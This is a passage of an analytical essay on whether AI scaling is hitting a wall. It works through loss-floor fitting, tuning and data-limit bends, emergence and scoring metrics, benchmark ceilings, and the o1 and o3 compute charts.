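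Suppose a developer has four training runs, at 10^20, 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, and their losses lie exactly on the example curve. The developer doesn't know the loss floor, so he assumes one, subtracts it from each loss and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the results.

| Assumed floor | Fitted exponent | Largest miss on the four runs | Predicted loss at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
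| 0 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 1.53 |
| 1.5 | 0.114 | 0.014 | 1.74 |
| 1.7 (true) | 0.154 | 0 | 1.82 |
| 1.8 | 0.188 | 0.014 | 1.87 |

A careful developer might reject the floor of zero, because its error is larger than the variation in loss between otherwise identical runs, about 0.02. The floors of 1.5 and 1.8 both fit within that margin, but their predictions for 10^26 FLOP differ by 0.12, more than twice the reduction in loss from the last tenfold increase in compute. Suppose the big model lands on the true curve, at 1.82. A developer who had assumed a floor of 1.5 would find the loss 0.07 higher than predicted and might well announce a scaling wall. One who had assumed 1.8 would find it 0.05 lower than predicted and might announce an acceleration.

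More runs over a wider range narrow the choice, but perhaps less than one would hope. Hoffmann's team had over 400 models, and the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues still raised the estimated floor from 1.69 to 1.82.

It's also possible that no single power law describes the excess loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* trained models of 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters and fitted a formula with two slopes:

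L = a + b × C^(−c) + e × C^(−f)

Here a is the floor. The term with the larger exponent shrinks faster, so it matters mainly at small scale, and the other term sets the slope at large scale. Even with the floor subtracted, the curve on a log-log chart bends from a steeper line to a shallower one. Someone who sees only the transition could mistake it for the start of a plateau, even though the loss keeps falling along a second power law. The formula's two extra constants can also compensate for an error in the floor, so a good fit doesn't prove that the second slope exists.

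The *scaling laws literature review* by the research group Epoch AI cites work by Caballero and colleagues (2022) that found breaks in scaling curves, or changes of slope, hard to predict from smaller-scale data. A long straight line on a log-log chart is therefore weaker evidence about the next tenfold increase in scale than it looks.

One way to estimate the floor is to use whole training curves instead of final losses. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, trained transformers (the usual architecture of language models) of about 10 to 80 million parameters on encoded images and records of chess games. They subtracted the estimated floor from each run's loss, then rescaled the run so that its final compute and excess loss both equalled one. The curves of small and large models almost exactly coincided.

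The algebra shows why the floor has to come off first. Let the excess loss after t tokens, for a model with p parameters, be t^(−μ) + p^(−ν). At the best split of compute the two terms stay in a fixed ratio, r = ν/μ, whatever the model's size. A fraction x of the way through training, the excess loss divided by its final value is

(r × x^(−μ) + 1) / (r + 1)

The model size p has dropped out, so every model follows the same curve. If some of the floor remains in the loss, p no longer cancels and the curves separate. Qiu and colleagues found that using values far from the estimated floor spoiled the match. Their models were small and neither task was ordinary prose, so the method has not yet been shown to work on large language models, but it uses far more data than a line through a few end points.

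### Bends from poor tuning

Some bends remain even after subtracting the correct loss floor. Often the cause is how the models were trained. For instance, the best learning rate can change with model size. If a developer keeps the old rate, each larger model falls a little further short of what it could have achieved, and the curve flattens as if scaling were becoming less effective.

Qiu and colleagues produced errors like this on purpose. In their chess experiment, the best number of training tokens grew as model size to the power 1.02. Using 1.2 instead made the final losses only slightly worse, but the rescaled curves clearly separated. In a simpler network, they replaced a learning rate adjusted for size with a constant one. The curves separated even among small models whose final losses were nearly identical, so the check can catch bad tuning before it shows up in the scaling law.

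In *Leon Lang's Shortform* on LessWrong, Lang suggested that people who talk of bending scaling laws might be forgetting the loss floor. The pseudonymous writer Gwern doubted this because the usual fits already include a floor, and thought a bend more often came from a badly chosen training setting. Gwern added that scaling is much easier to break than to improve, so a curve that bends towards worse results is less interesting than one that bends towards better results. That seems right as a rule of thumb for a single disappointing run, but it is less convincing when several developers, each with strong reasons to tune well, report the same shortfall.

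The original scaling-law charts may also have had this problem. *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧*, a Chinese news article from 新智元, reports that Diogo Almeida, who worked on large models at OpenAI at the time, blames the learning-rate schedule, as Hoffmann's team had. He says progress levelled off near the end of each run because the updates to the model's weights had become tiny, and researchers concluded that the models had no more to learn from extra data. The article also mentions a different explanation, common in later research and discussed by Weng, that the OpenAI and DeepMind teams counted parameters differently. Both explanations could be partly true.

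### Bends from a shortage of data

A shortage of new text produces a bend that better tuning may not remove. The Chinchilla formula assumes that a developer with more compute can always increase both model size and training data. If only a trillion tokens are available, the data penalty stays at 410.7 / (10^12)^0.28, or about 0.18, and the loss cannot fall below 1.87 however large the model becomes. Subtracting the true floor of 1.69 won't straighten the curve, because the loss is approaching 1.87 instead. With ten trillion tokens, it would approach 1.78.

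Developers can also train on the same text several times, which the Chinchilla formula cannot represent. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, therefore separate the number of different examples available, D, from the total number the model sees, T, counting repeats:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h / (1 + h)

h = a / N^α + b / T^β + c × N^γ / D^δ

E is the true floor, and L₀ is the loss of a model that guesses every token with equal probability, about 10.4 for a vocabulary of 32,000. The quantity h is the sum of three handicaps: a model that is too small, too little training, and overfitting. Training on the same text again raises T, which reduces the second handicap but not overfitting. Overfitting gets worse as the model grows and better only as D grows.

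Any fixed amount of data therefore has a best model size, and the loss at that size is an effective floor, higher than the true one. Larger models do worse, even with unlimited compute. Bryant and Liu saw this pattern when they trained networks to recognise handwritten digits using between 10 and 60,000 images. The lowest achievable loss fell as they added images, and with all 60,000 the best network had about 250,000 parameters.

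Their evidence for language is weaker. Across all their datasets, the formula predicted held-out runs better than competing formulas in 16 of 18 comparisons, including refits of five published collections of language-model runs. But only one of those five includes repeated text. In their own language experiment, which used simple stories, a competing formula was better at predicting runs that used more compute from runs that used less. The general mechanism is hard to dispute, but the formula can't yet be used to determine how close frontier developers are to an effective floor.

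Adding new text is both the remedy for a data limit and a way to test for one. If a flat loss curve then starts falling again, it had not reached the true floor.

### Do small exponents amount to a wall?

Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi, in *The wall confronting large language models* (2025), argue that the scaling laws themselves are the barrier. In their view, the exponents are so small that making a language model larger barely reduces the uncertainty of its predictions, and reaching the reliability that science demands is intractable by any reasonable measure. They suspect that the exponents are low because neural networks can turn simple bell-shaped inputs into outputs with quite different distributions. This ability gives the networks much of their power to learn, but it may also let errors accumulate.

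The exponents support their argument. To cut an error tenfold, a method with exponent α needs 10^(1/α) times the compute. Averaging random samples has an exponent of one half, so it needs a hundred times as much. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154, a tenfold cut in excess loss takes about three million times as much, and with Kaplan's 0.050, a tenfold cut in total loss would take 10^20 times as much, if the loss floor allowed it. No developer will soon train a model with three million times the compute of today's largest.

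But Coveney and Succi's wall has no particular location on the compute axis, because a power law removes the same percentage of the excess loss with every tenfold increase in compute. Their argument applied just as well at 10^20 FLOP as it does now. Anyone persuaded by it then would have missed the next six tenfold increases, which remove 88 per cent of the excess loss on the example curve. The argument also depends on the scaling law continuing to hold, whereas a plateau would mean that the law had failed.

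Compute needs also depend on more than the exponent. Lu reads diminishing returns as a rising burden, and the size of that burden depends on how efficiently hardware and software turn physical resources into useful training. Forethought's essay cites Epoch AI's estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold a year while better algorithms have cut the compute needed about threefold, for a combined factor of 12 a year. Six years at that pace would supply the factor of three million, but would take about 4,000 times the physical compute, which may be unaffordable. Ord is right that better algorithms of this kind don't change the exponent. A tenfold cut would therefore be enormously expensive, but whether it is possible depends on budgets, chips and algorithms that the exponent doesn't describe.

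Loss is also a poor measure of scientific reliability. It averages over every token, including many where several words would fit equally well. A tenfold cut in excess loss needn't mean a tenfold cut in wrong answers. The paper's doubts about reliability could still be justified, but they would need evidence from task performance.

### The extrapolation test

The pseudonymous writer Gwern points out in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* that returns to scaling have always diminished, so the phrase "diminishing returns" is informative only if it means results worse than an extrapolation of the known power laws.

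The criterion is hard to apply because the expected change in measured loss is small. On the example curve, tripling compute from 10^25 FLOP should reduce the excess loss by 16 per cent, from 0.170 to 0.143. The total loss, which is what the developer measures, should fall by 1.4 per cent, from 1.870 to 1.843. If scaling had stopped at 10^25 FLOP, the new model's total loss would stay at 1.870. Distinguishing the two cases therefore requires detecting a difference of 0.027, which is not much more than the variation between identical runs.

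Ordinary fitting errors are larger than that. When Bryant and Liu fitted the Chinchilla formula to the runs that used less compute in the five published collections and used it to predict the tenth that used the most, the formula's typical error ranged from about 2 to about 10 per cent of the loss. The four-run fits show how such errors can mislead. The fit with a floor of 1.8 predicts a loss of 1.885 for the tripled model, so a model that had stopped improving at 1.870 would seem to be doing better than predicted. The fit with a floor of 1.5 predicts 1.781, so a model exactly on the true curve would seem to be doing much worse than predicted.

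A larger increase in compute makes the test more decisive. Over a hundredfold increase from 10^25 FLOP, the predicted fall in total loss is 0.086, or 4.6 per cent. That could be detected with the better fits in Bryant and Liu's comparison, but still not with the worse ones. Fitting to runs closer to the frontier also helps, because the law is then extrapolated less far. The new model needs the same test text and tokenizer as the old ones, enough fresh data and properly tuned settings. Otherwise, a shortfall will be little evidence about scaling itself.

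## Why test scores can look flat while loss falls

Most public arguments about an AI plateau use test scores, since developers rarely publish their losses. A score, usually the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, depends on the loss but doesn't change in proportion to it. While the excess loss keeps falling by 30 per cent with every tenfold increase in compute, a score can stay near zero, climb steeply and then level off.

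### An answer that needs ten correct tokens

The probability that a model gave a token is e^(−loss), so a loss of 0.105 means a probability of 0.9. If an answer is several tokens long and the test gives credit only for a complete match, the chance of a correct answer is the product of the tokens' probabilities, where each is the probability given that the earlier tokens were right. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.9^10, or 35 per cent. With the same loss on every token,

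score = e^(−10 × loss per token)

We now assume that the loss on each answer token follows the example curve of excess loss. We use excess loss because the answer tokens are fully predictable when a question has only one acceptable answer, such as a sum, so their loss floor is zero.

| Compute (FLOP) | Loss per answer token | Probability of each token | Score on ten-token answers | Gain in points |
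|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.00 | 37% | 0.005% | – |
| 10^21 | 0.70 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 10^22 | 0.49 | 61% | 0.7% | 0.6 |
| 10^23 | 0.35 | 71% | 3.2% | 2 |
| 10^24 | 0.24 | 78% | 8.9% | 6 |
| 10^25 | 0.17 | 84% | 18.3% | 9 |
| 10^26 | 0.12 | 89% | 30.4% | 12 |
| 10^27 | 0.08 | 92% | 43.4% | 13 |
| 10^28 | 0.06 | 94% | 55.6% | 12 |
| 10^29 | 0.04 | 96% | 66.3% | 11 |
| 10^30 | 0.03 | 97% | 74.9% | 9 |

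A log-compute chart of these scores that stopped at 10^22 FLOP would make the model family appear to have learned almost nothing from a hundredfold increase in compute. Extending the chart to 10^26 would show scores rising sharply, and extending it to 10^30 would show the rise slowing, even though the exponent is 0.154 in every row.

To find the turning point, let u be ten times the loss per token, so that the score is e^(−u). A 1 per cent increase in compute lowers u by 0.154 per cent, which raises the score by an amount proportional to u × e^(−u). That product is largest at u = 1, where the score is e^(−1), or 37 per cent. Each tenfold step in compute therefore adds more points than the one before until the score reaches 37 per cent, and fewer after that. In the example, the gain peaks at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, at 13 points per tenfold step.

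Gains in the score start to slow at 37 per cent whatever the length of the answer, but models need more compute to reach that point on longer answers. With the same loss, a one-token answer passes 37 per cent at 10^20 FLOP, so its gains are already slowing when the table begins. Between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the one-token score rises from 84 to 89 per cent, while the ten-token score rises by 12 points. Someone comparing the same two models would report that progress was fading if they had only the one-token test, and that it was speeding up if they had only the ten-token test.

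Nearly all of the take-off comes from the logarithmic axis. On a linear axis, the ten-token curve rises more and more slowly once the score passes about 0.06 per cent, and 60 per cent of the rise up to 10^26 FLOP happens in the first tenth of the axis.

On a real test, some questions are harder than others, and some tokens within an answer are much harder than others. The overall score therefore combines many S-curves and usually rises more gradually than any one of them. The formula also assumes that the model picks tokens at random according to its probabilities. A model that always outputs its most likely token gets a token right as soon as the correct one becomes more likely than any other, so it can switch abruptly from wrong to right.

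### Flatness near the bottom of a test

Guessing can obscure early progress on multiple-choice tests. With four options, a model that knows nothing scores about 25 per cent. If a model knows the answers to the percentage of questions shown in the ten-token column and guesses the rest, its score rises only from 25.0 to 27.4 per cent between 10^20 and 10^23 FLOP. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) reduces this effect by offering ten options instead of the four in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. That lowers the guessing level to 10 per cent and leaves more of the scale for measuring knowledge.

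A small test can hide the same progress. A model with a true score of about 0.7 per cent has a 48 per cent chance of getting none of 100 questions right, and a model at about 0.1 per cent has a 91 per cent chance, even though the first is about eight times as likely to answer any given question correctly. A tester would need about 11,000 questions to expect ten correct answers from the weaker model. On a four-option test with 100 questions, chance alone typically moves a guesser's score by about 4 points either way, which is more than the whole rise from 25.0 to 27.4.

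A multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed the usual calculation of this score step by step for five families of models on twelve tests. The calculation begins with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct option, out of everything it could have written. Removing the logarithm gives the probability itself. Dividing this by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct option's share. The model's answer is marked correct if that share is larger than any other option's.

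A model can get better at predicting the right answer and still score worse on a multiple-choice test, because the score depends on the correct option's share of the probability given to all the options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and its three rivals 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. The correct option has half the total, and the model gets the mark. A larger model gives the correct option 0.04, which lowers the loss on it by 0.69, but it also gives the strongest rival 0.05, because it has learned that both are plausible. If the other two options are unchanged, the correct option's share drops to 40 per cent, below the rival's 50 per cent, and the model loses the mark.

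For each question in several tests, Schaeffer and colleagues computed the correlation between models' compute and their results. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90 per cent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the log-probability of the correct option. Only 40 per cent did when the probability of the correct option was divided by the total for all the listed options, and marking answers right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The other tests had similar patterns. Replacing the mark with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities and so gives partial credit, did little to restore the correlations, because it too depends on the wrong options. The models were small by current standards, with up to 13 billion parameters, but the division works the same way at any size.

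### Whether the metric creates the jump

The dispute over emergence already centred on scoring rules. The ten-token example uses a version of the formula in Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), which raises a per-token probability to the power of the answer's length. The formula assumes that the tokens are independent. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that they aren't, but the paper's predictions still held up well.

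To test the idea, the team had four models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When the team gave credit only for completely correct answers, the models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly on answers of four or five digits. Performance improved smoothly with model size when the team instead counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs. With many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on complete answers, and scores fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tasks, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

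In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found a loss threshold that the formula doesn't explain. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, tested them repeatedly during training on twelve English and Chinese datasets, and plotted the scores against loss. On eight datasets, scores rose from the start. On the other four, which were MMLU, GSM8K (maths word problems) and two Chinese counterparts, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. That value depends on the text and tokenizer they used, so it can't be expected to apply to other models.

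They then rescored MMLU and its Chinese counterpart with metrics that give partial credit. The probability that models assigned to the correct option stayed flat until loss reached the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the value for a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25 per cent. Models whose loss was still above the threshold were becoming less confident in wrong answers, but no better at identifying the right ones.

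That is good evidence against the claim that smoother scoring always removes a jump. It isn't decisive, because both partial-credit rules still involve the wrong options, and Schaeffer and colleagues' 2024 results suggest that including them weakens the link to scale. The probability of the correct answer, out of everything the model could have written, may have been rising all along. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, raises the broader objection that tasks such as modular arithmetic and phonetic transcription still show discontinuities after a change of metric. It also criticises the statistic that the 2023 paper used to look for emergence in BIG-Bench. Four models with scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would get an emergence value of 8.5, below that paper's threshold, although the last step is plainly a jump.

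Some jumps in test scores may come from randomness in training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small models trained to add numbers differed only in their random seed, yet their results fell into two clusters. The clusters remained when the models were scored on a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer. A chart with one model at each size could therefore show a jump at almost any point, depending on which seeds succeeded.

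The scoring method explains much of the flatness on tests that require long exact answers, but probably not all of it on other tests. The dispute matters less to the question of a plateau than it seems, because more compute may still raise scores under either explanation. If the metric is responsible, the model is improving by amounts the test can't detect. If Du and colleagues are right about thresholds, the loss hasn't yet fallen far enough for scores to rise. The flat part of the chart doesn't show how large any gain would be, and Du and colleagues warn that larger models may bring no new thresholds.

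### Predicting scores from loss

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, looked for a formula that would connect loss with scores on ordinary tests. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text and related the average error on a set of tests to the loss L:

error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

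Here ε is roughly the error from guessing, and k and γ are fitted constants. The score on ten-token answers has this form, with ε = 1 and γ = 10. Gadre and colleagues point out that the formula in the 2023 emergence paper is a special case of theirs.

Using runs with a twentieth of the compute, the formula predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 17 tests to within 0.05 per cent for one text collection and within 3 per cent for the worst of the three. Its predictions for individual tests were less reliable. On HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday situation continues, the predicted error was off by 80, 26 and 82 per cent for the three collections. The MMLU predictions were all within 3 per cent, but they may have been easy to make, because models of this size and training length still scored at chance in Du and colleagues' experiments and a flat trend is simple to extend.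 Even the prediction of the average depended on including a fairly large model in the fit. Without the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the prediction error rose from 0.05 to 10.64 per cent.

The approach assumes that two models with the same loss get the same score. Du and colleagues found this across model sizes, and *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports it for models of 14 to 600 million parameters, some trained on repeated text and some on paraphrases. In that paper, all the runs fell on one curve of score against loss for each task. The assumption is much less reliable when the training text changes. In Gadre and colleagues' experiments, models trained on the C4 collection had the lowest loss on held-out C4 text but did no better on the tests than models trained on the other two collections. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026)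 also cites work in which models with identical pretraining loss differed substantially on tasks. A developer can therefore change a score without changing the loss by using different text or by changing the training that follows pretraining.

### Are single tests predictable?

Two recent studies seem to give opposite answers. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss altogether. At Apple, they made 130 training runs with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, and fitted scores on twelve well-known tests directly to compute:

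−log(score) = A / C^α

The ten-token example follows this equation exactly, with α = 0.154. On a log-log chart, −log(score) is a straight line. For multiple-choice tests, the team first subtracted the score expected from guessing and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1.

The equation, fitted to runs below 6 × 10^21 FLOP, predicted the scores of larger models with an average error of 2.0 percentage points. The errors ranged from half a point on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 points on GSM8K. Krajewski and colleagues also compared the direct fit with two methods that first predict loss from compute and then predict the score from that loss. The average error was 1.5 points for the direct fit and 4.4 and 4.7 points for the two-step methods. They attribute the two-step methods' larger errors to mistakes accumulating from one step to the next.

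Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the 46 tests that Gadre and colleagues had used and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend or shot up late. Small changes in the set-up could also change the pattern. CommonsenseQA scores went up and down in Gadre and colleagues' data but improved cleanly in another group's, where the questions had a different number of answer choices. Measuring the loss on a different text could even reverse which training dataset looked better.

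Much of the disagreement comes from which cases each team counted. Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because those scores were too noisy, which removed the flat start of every curve. They also used one training recipe and one mixture of text, chose popular tests, and predicted scores for models with at most 6.7 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, less than one tenfold step. When they trained on C4 alone, scores on maths and code fell to chance. They acknowledge that reliable prediction begins only above a compute threshold that differs from test to test.

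Lourie and colleagues kept every test, including those on which most of the models were probably guessing. Gadre and colleagues had found only 17 of the 46 tests on which any of their 154-million-parameter models scored 10 points above chance. Scores that show no trend at that scale may be at the start of an S-curve. The ten-token example follows a regular formula, but on a chart it would look like the late jumps that Lourie and colleagues count as irregular. They also attribute the lack of a trend on one test, BoolQ, to the models covering too narrow a range of losses.

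Chance-level performance can't be the whole explanation, because CommonsenseQA was among the 17 tests that small models could handle, and its scores still went up and down. Poor tuning may also be a cause, since Gadre and colleagues tuned their models at one ratio of tokens to parameters and reused the settings at the others. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that even the loss follows no visible scaling law in models of 4 to 34 million parameters if the developer tries only 4 training configurations at each size. With 256 configurations, the law was accurate. They repeat the 39 per cent figure but draw a milder conclusion from it: if the training text stays fixed, lower loss indicates greater capability, even when nobody can say in advance which capability.

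Krajewski and colleagues have the better evidence on tests that a model can already partly do, which are the tests people usually cite as evidence of a plateau. Their result covers a short extrapolation from one training recipe, so it doesn't justify a forecast over several tenfold increases in compute. Lourie and colleagues are right that scores on a single unfamiliar test can change in almost any way. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that averaging causes some of this unpredictability. A network given the losses on individual tokens predicted scores on 66 tasks 44 per cent better than the usual logistic curves did. The average loss may hide changes in the tokens a given test depends on.

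Larger collections of finished models give results closer to Krajewski and colleagues'. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered scores from about 7,000 models on six tests and estimated, for each amount of pretraining compute, the score that only the best 2 per cent exceeded. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, these scores formed an S-curve. On four of the tests, a curve fitted to one period's models also fitted the next period's. On a set of hard competition maths problems, the curve kept moving up over time. The estimated best attainable score on those problems for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3 per cent at the start of the data to 94 per cent at the end, so much of the progress came from something other than size.

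### Ceilings, and a "scaling wall" at 90 per cent

Test scores also stop rising when they reach the test's ceiling, which is often below 100 per cent because some questions are faulty. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49 per cent of MMLU's questions contain errors. In the virology section, 57 per cent of the questions analysed had some fault, and 33 per cent had a wrong answer in the key. If a perfect model were marked wrong on every faulty question, it would score about 93.5 per cent. Some of those questions are merely unclear and a model may still get them right, so the true ceiling is probably a little higher.

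A test's ceiling affects a scaling chart in the same way that the floor of the loss does. If the ceiling is 95 per cent but the fit uses 100, the straight line on Krajewski and colleagues' log-log chart bends, and a reader who ignores the ceiling can mistake the bend for a failure of scaling.

Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, uses MMLU-Pro scores to argue that AI scaling faces a wall. He drew an S-curve of score against the logarithm of training compute, anchored by Llama 3 70B at about 10^24 FLOP and Claude 4.1 at about 10^25. The curve reaches 90 per cent, which he treats as a stand-in for human-like general intelligence, at 10^25 FLOP and levels off near 95 per cent. He concludes from the upper end of the curve that each further tenfold increase in compute adds only 1 to 2 percentage points, and that "scale alone is no longer the path to AGI".

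A model at 90 per cent under a ceiling of 95 has 5 points left to gain from any amount of compute. To see how much of the small return is due to that, take the power law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted, give it the example curve's exponent of 0.154, and let it continue without any slowdown:

| Starting score | Ceiling | Gain from the next tenfold step | From the one after | From the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
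| 37% | 100% | 12.8 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| 90% | 100% | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 95% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

With Shukla's own ceiling, unbroken scaling would add about 1 to 1.5 points at each of the next two steps, almost the same as the figure he offers as evidence of a wall. On a test where the same model scored 37 per cent, the first step would add nearly 13 points. The exponent for MMLU-Pro might differ from 0.154, but the rows would still contrast at any plausible value. The gain is therefore small almost entirely because of the ceiling.

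The 95 per cent ceiling must come largely from the choice of formula, because two anchor points can't determine where an S-curve levels off. Shukla reports that several other families of curve gave nearly the same result at high compute, and takes this as a sign of robustness. But the alternatives he names, such as the Gompertz curve, also level off, so their agreement is weak evidence for a limit.

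His figures for the returns also vary. Besides the 1 to 2 points, the paper gives about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at 10^25 FLOP, about 3 at 10^26 and less than 1 beyond 10^27. The summary figure has a very small margin of error because it comes from a power law fitted to the tail of the S-curve's slope. That margin measures how well the power law matches the slope, and has little to do with how well either formula matches test results.

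Shukla also uses the wrong exponent for compute, taking 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues, who give it as the exponent for the number of parameters. Their formula gives a compute exponent of 0.154, by the derivation in Lourie and colleagues' 2026 paper. Gadre and colleagues' simpler version, which assumes equal exponents for parameters and data, would halve 0.34 to 0.17. Both 0.154 and 0.17 fall below Shukla's uncertainty band of 0.26 to 0.42. With 0.34, a tenfold increase in compute would cut the excess loss by 54 per cent instead of 30, so predicted scores would climb too steeply and reach their ceiling too early.

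The same numbers look surprisingly good as error rates. According to Shukla, going from 90 to 95 per cent takes 5.6 times the compute. That would halve the wrong answers, whereas halving the excess loss on the example curve takes about 90 times the compute. The tenfold increase in compute before that looks even better. Zhang and colleagues put the attainable score on MMLU-Pro at about 56 per cent for 10^24 FLOP, and Shukla's curve is at 90 per cent for 10^25. The two figures come from different ways of running the test and different kinds of training after pretraining, so the 34-point gap isn't a clean measure of the effect of compute, but it still makes this an odd range in which to claim a plateau.

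Zhang and colleagues' results on MMLU-Pro also suggest that scale can still help. Even at the end of their data, the best attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model was about 52 per cent, and larger models scored clearly higher. Shukla is right that a company whose needs resemble MMLU-Pro has little reason to pay for a model with ten times the compute once it has one that scores 90 per cent. But a harder test is more informative about whether the models themselves have stopped improving. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that models now approach the maximum score within months on tests meant to last for years. On Humanity's Last Exam, which was designed to be hard for AI, the leading models' scores rose by 30 percentage points within a year.

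## Charts of accuracy against reasoning and reinforcement-learning compute

Developers can use compute for more than pretraining. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the reasoning that led to good answers. A developer can put more compute into this training. They can also use more compute when the model answers, usually called "inference" or "test-time" compute, by letting it reason for longer or make more attempts.

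### The o1 chart

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 with a two-panel chart of its accuracy on AIME, a hard 15-question maths exam for American high-school students, with one attempt per question. The left panel plots accuracy against the compute used in reinforcement learning, and the right panel plots it against the compute used to answer the questions. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and have no numbers on them. The dots in each panel rise in a roughly straight line.

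Without numbers on the compute axis, the width of a panel could represent a tenfold increase in compute or a millionfold one. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord infers that each panel covers almost exactly a hundredfold increase. On his reading, that increase raises accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent when applied to answering compute, but only from about 33 to 66 per cent when applied to RL compute.

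The answering line rises 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, so each point takes about 8 per cent more compute (10^(1/30) ≈ 1.08). The RL line is about half as steep, at 15 points per tenfold increase, so each point takes about 17 per cent more.

| AIME accuracy | Answering compute (start = 1) | RL compute (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 40% | 4.6 | 22 |
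| 50% | 10 | 100 |
| 60% | 22 | 460 |
| 70% | 46 | 2,200 |
| 80% | 100 | 10,000 |

Each extra percentage point of accuracy takes 8 per cent more answering compute, and these increases compound, so going from 79 to 80 per cent takes about 93 times as much extra compute as going from 20 to 21. Whether that is expensive depends on the starting amount, which OpenAI left out. If the cheapest answers cost a tenth of a cent, the most expensive would cost ten cents, and few users would care.

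### Repeated sampling gives a similar line

In Forethought's essay on log-x charts, Ord calls exponentially rising costs "the characteristic signature of brute force". He compares o1 with *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper by Bradley Brown and colleagues, who ran ordinary models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best solution. This is practical when answers are easy to check. Their results also looked fairly straight between about 20 and 80 per cent when plotted against the logarithm of the number of tries.

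A made-up benchmark helps explain why. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, it solves it at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which becomes likely once k is well above 1/p. Suppose the problems range evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from a 1-in-10 chance per try to a 1-in-10,000 chance. Each tenfold increase in tries then makes success likely on a similar number of new problems. With 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tries, the model solves 1, 12, 42, 74 and 97 per cent of them. The middle steps add about 30 points each, the same slope as o1's answering line, even though the model's reasoning never improves.

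A straight line therefore can't show whether o1 used its extra compute more effectively than brute force would. Ord guesses that it did, but he found little in the published data to confirm this or measure the difference.

OpenAI also reported that o1's accuracy on AIME was 74 per cent with one sample, 83 per cent with the most common answer among 64 samples, and 93 per cent when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples. A version with extra programming training scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with 50 submissions per problem. Random submissions would have scored 156 on average, so selection added 57 points. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score was 362, above the gold-medal threshold.

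### o3 and the ARC-AGI puzzles

Three months after o1, OpenAI previewed its successor, o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports its scores on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people and had been very hard for language models. The model scored 75.7 per cent with 6 samples per puzzle, and 87.5 per cent with 1,024 samples and 172 times the compute. The best o1 result on the same chart was 32 per cent.

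Many people read the chart as showing three months of progress. Ord objects that it never shows the two models at the same budget. The cheaper o3 run used more than 10 times the compute of the cheapest o1 run, and the more expensive one used more than 1,000 times as much. The logarithmic cost axis makes that gap look modest. OpenAI had also trained this o3 on 75 per cent of the benchmark's public training puzzles. Ord thinks o3 was probably better at a given cost, but he considers the chart weak evidence for it.

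ARC Prize rejected the brute-force explanation, arguing that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to o3's scores. This is plausible, since GPT-4o scored only 5 per cent. But ARC Prize also notes that simple enumeration of candidate programs had reached up to 50 per cent years earlier, so high scores from search alone were possible. Using 172 times the compute roughly halved o3's error rate, from 24.3 to 12.5 per cent.

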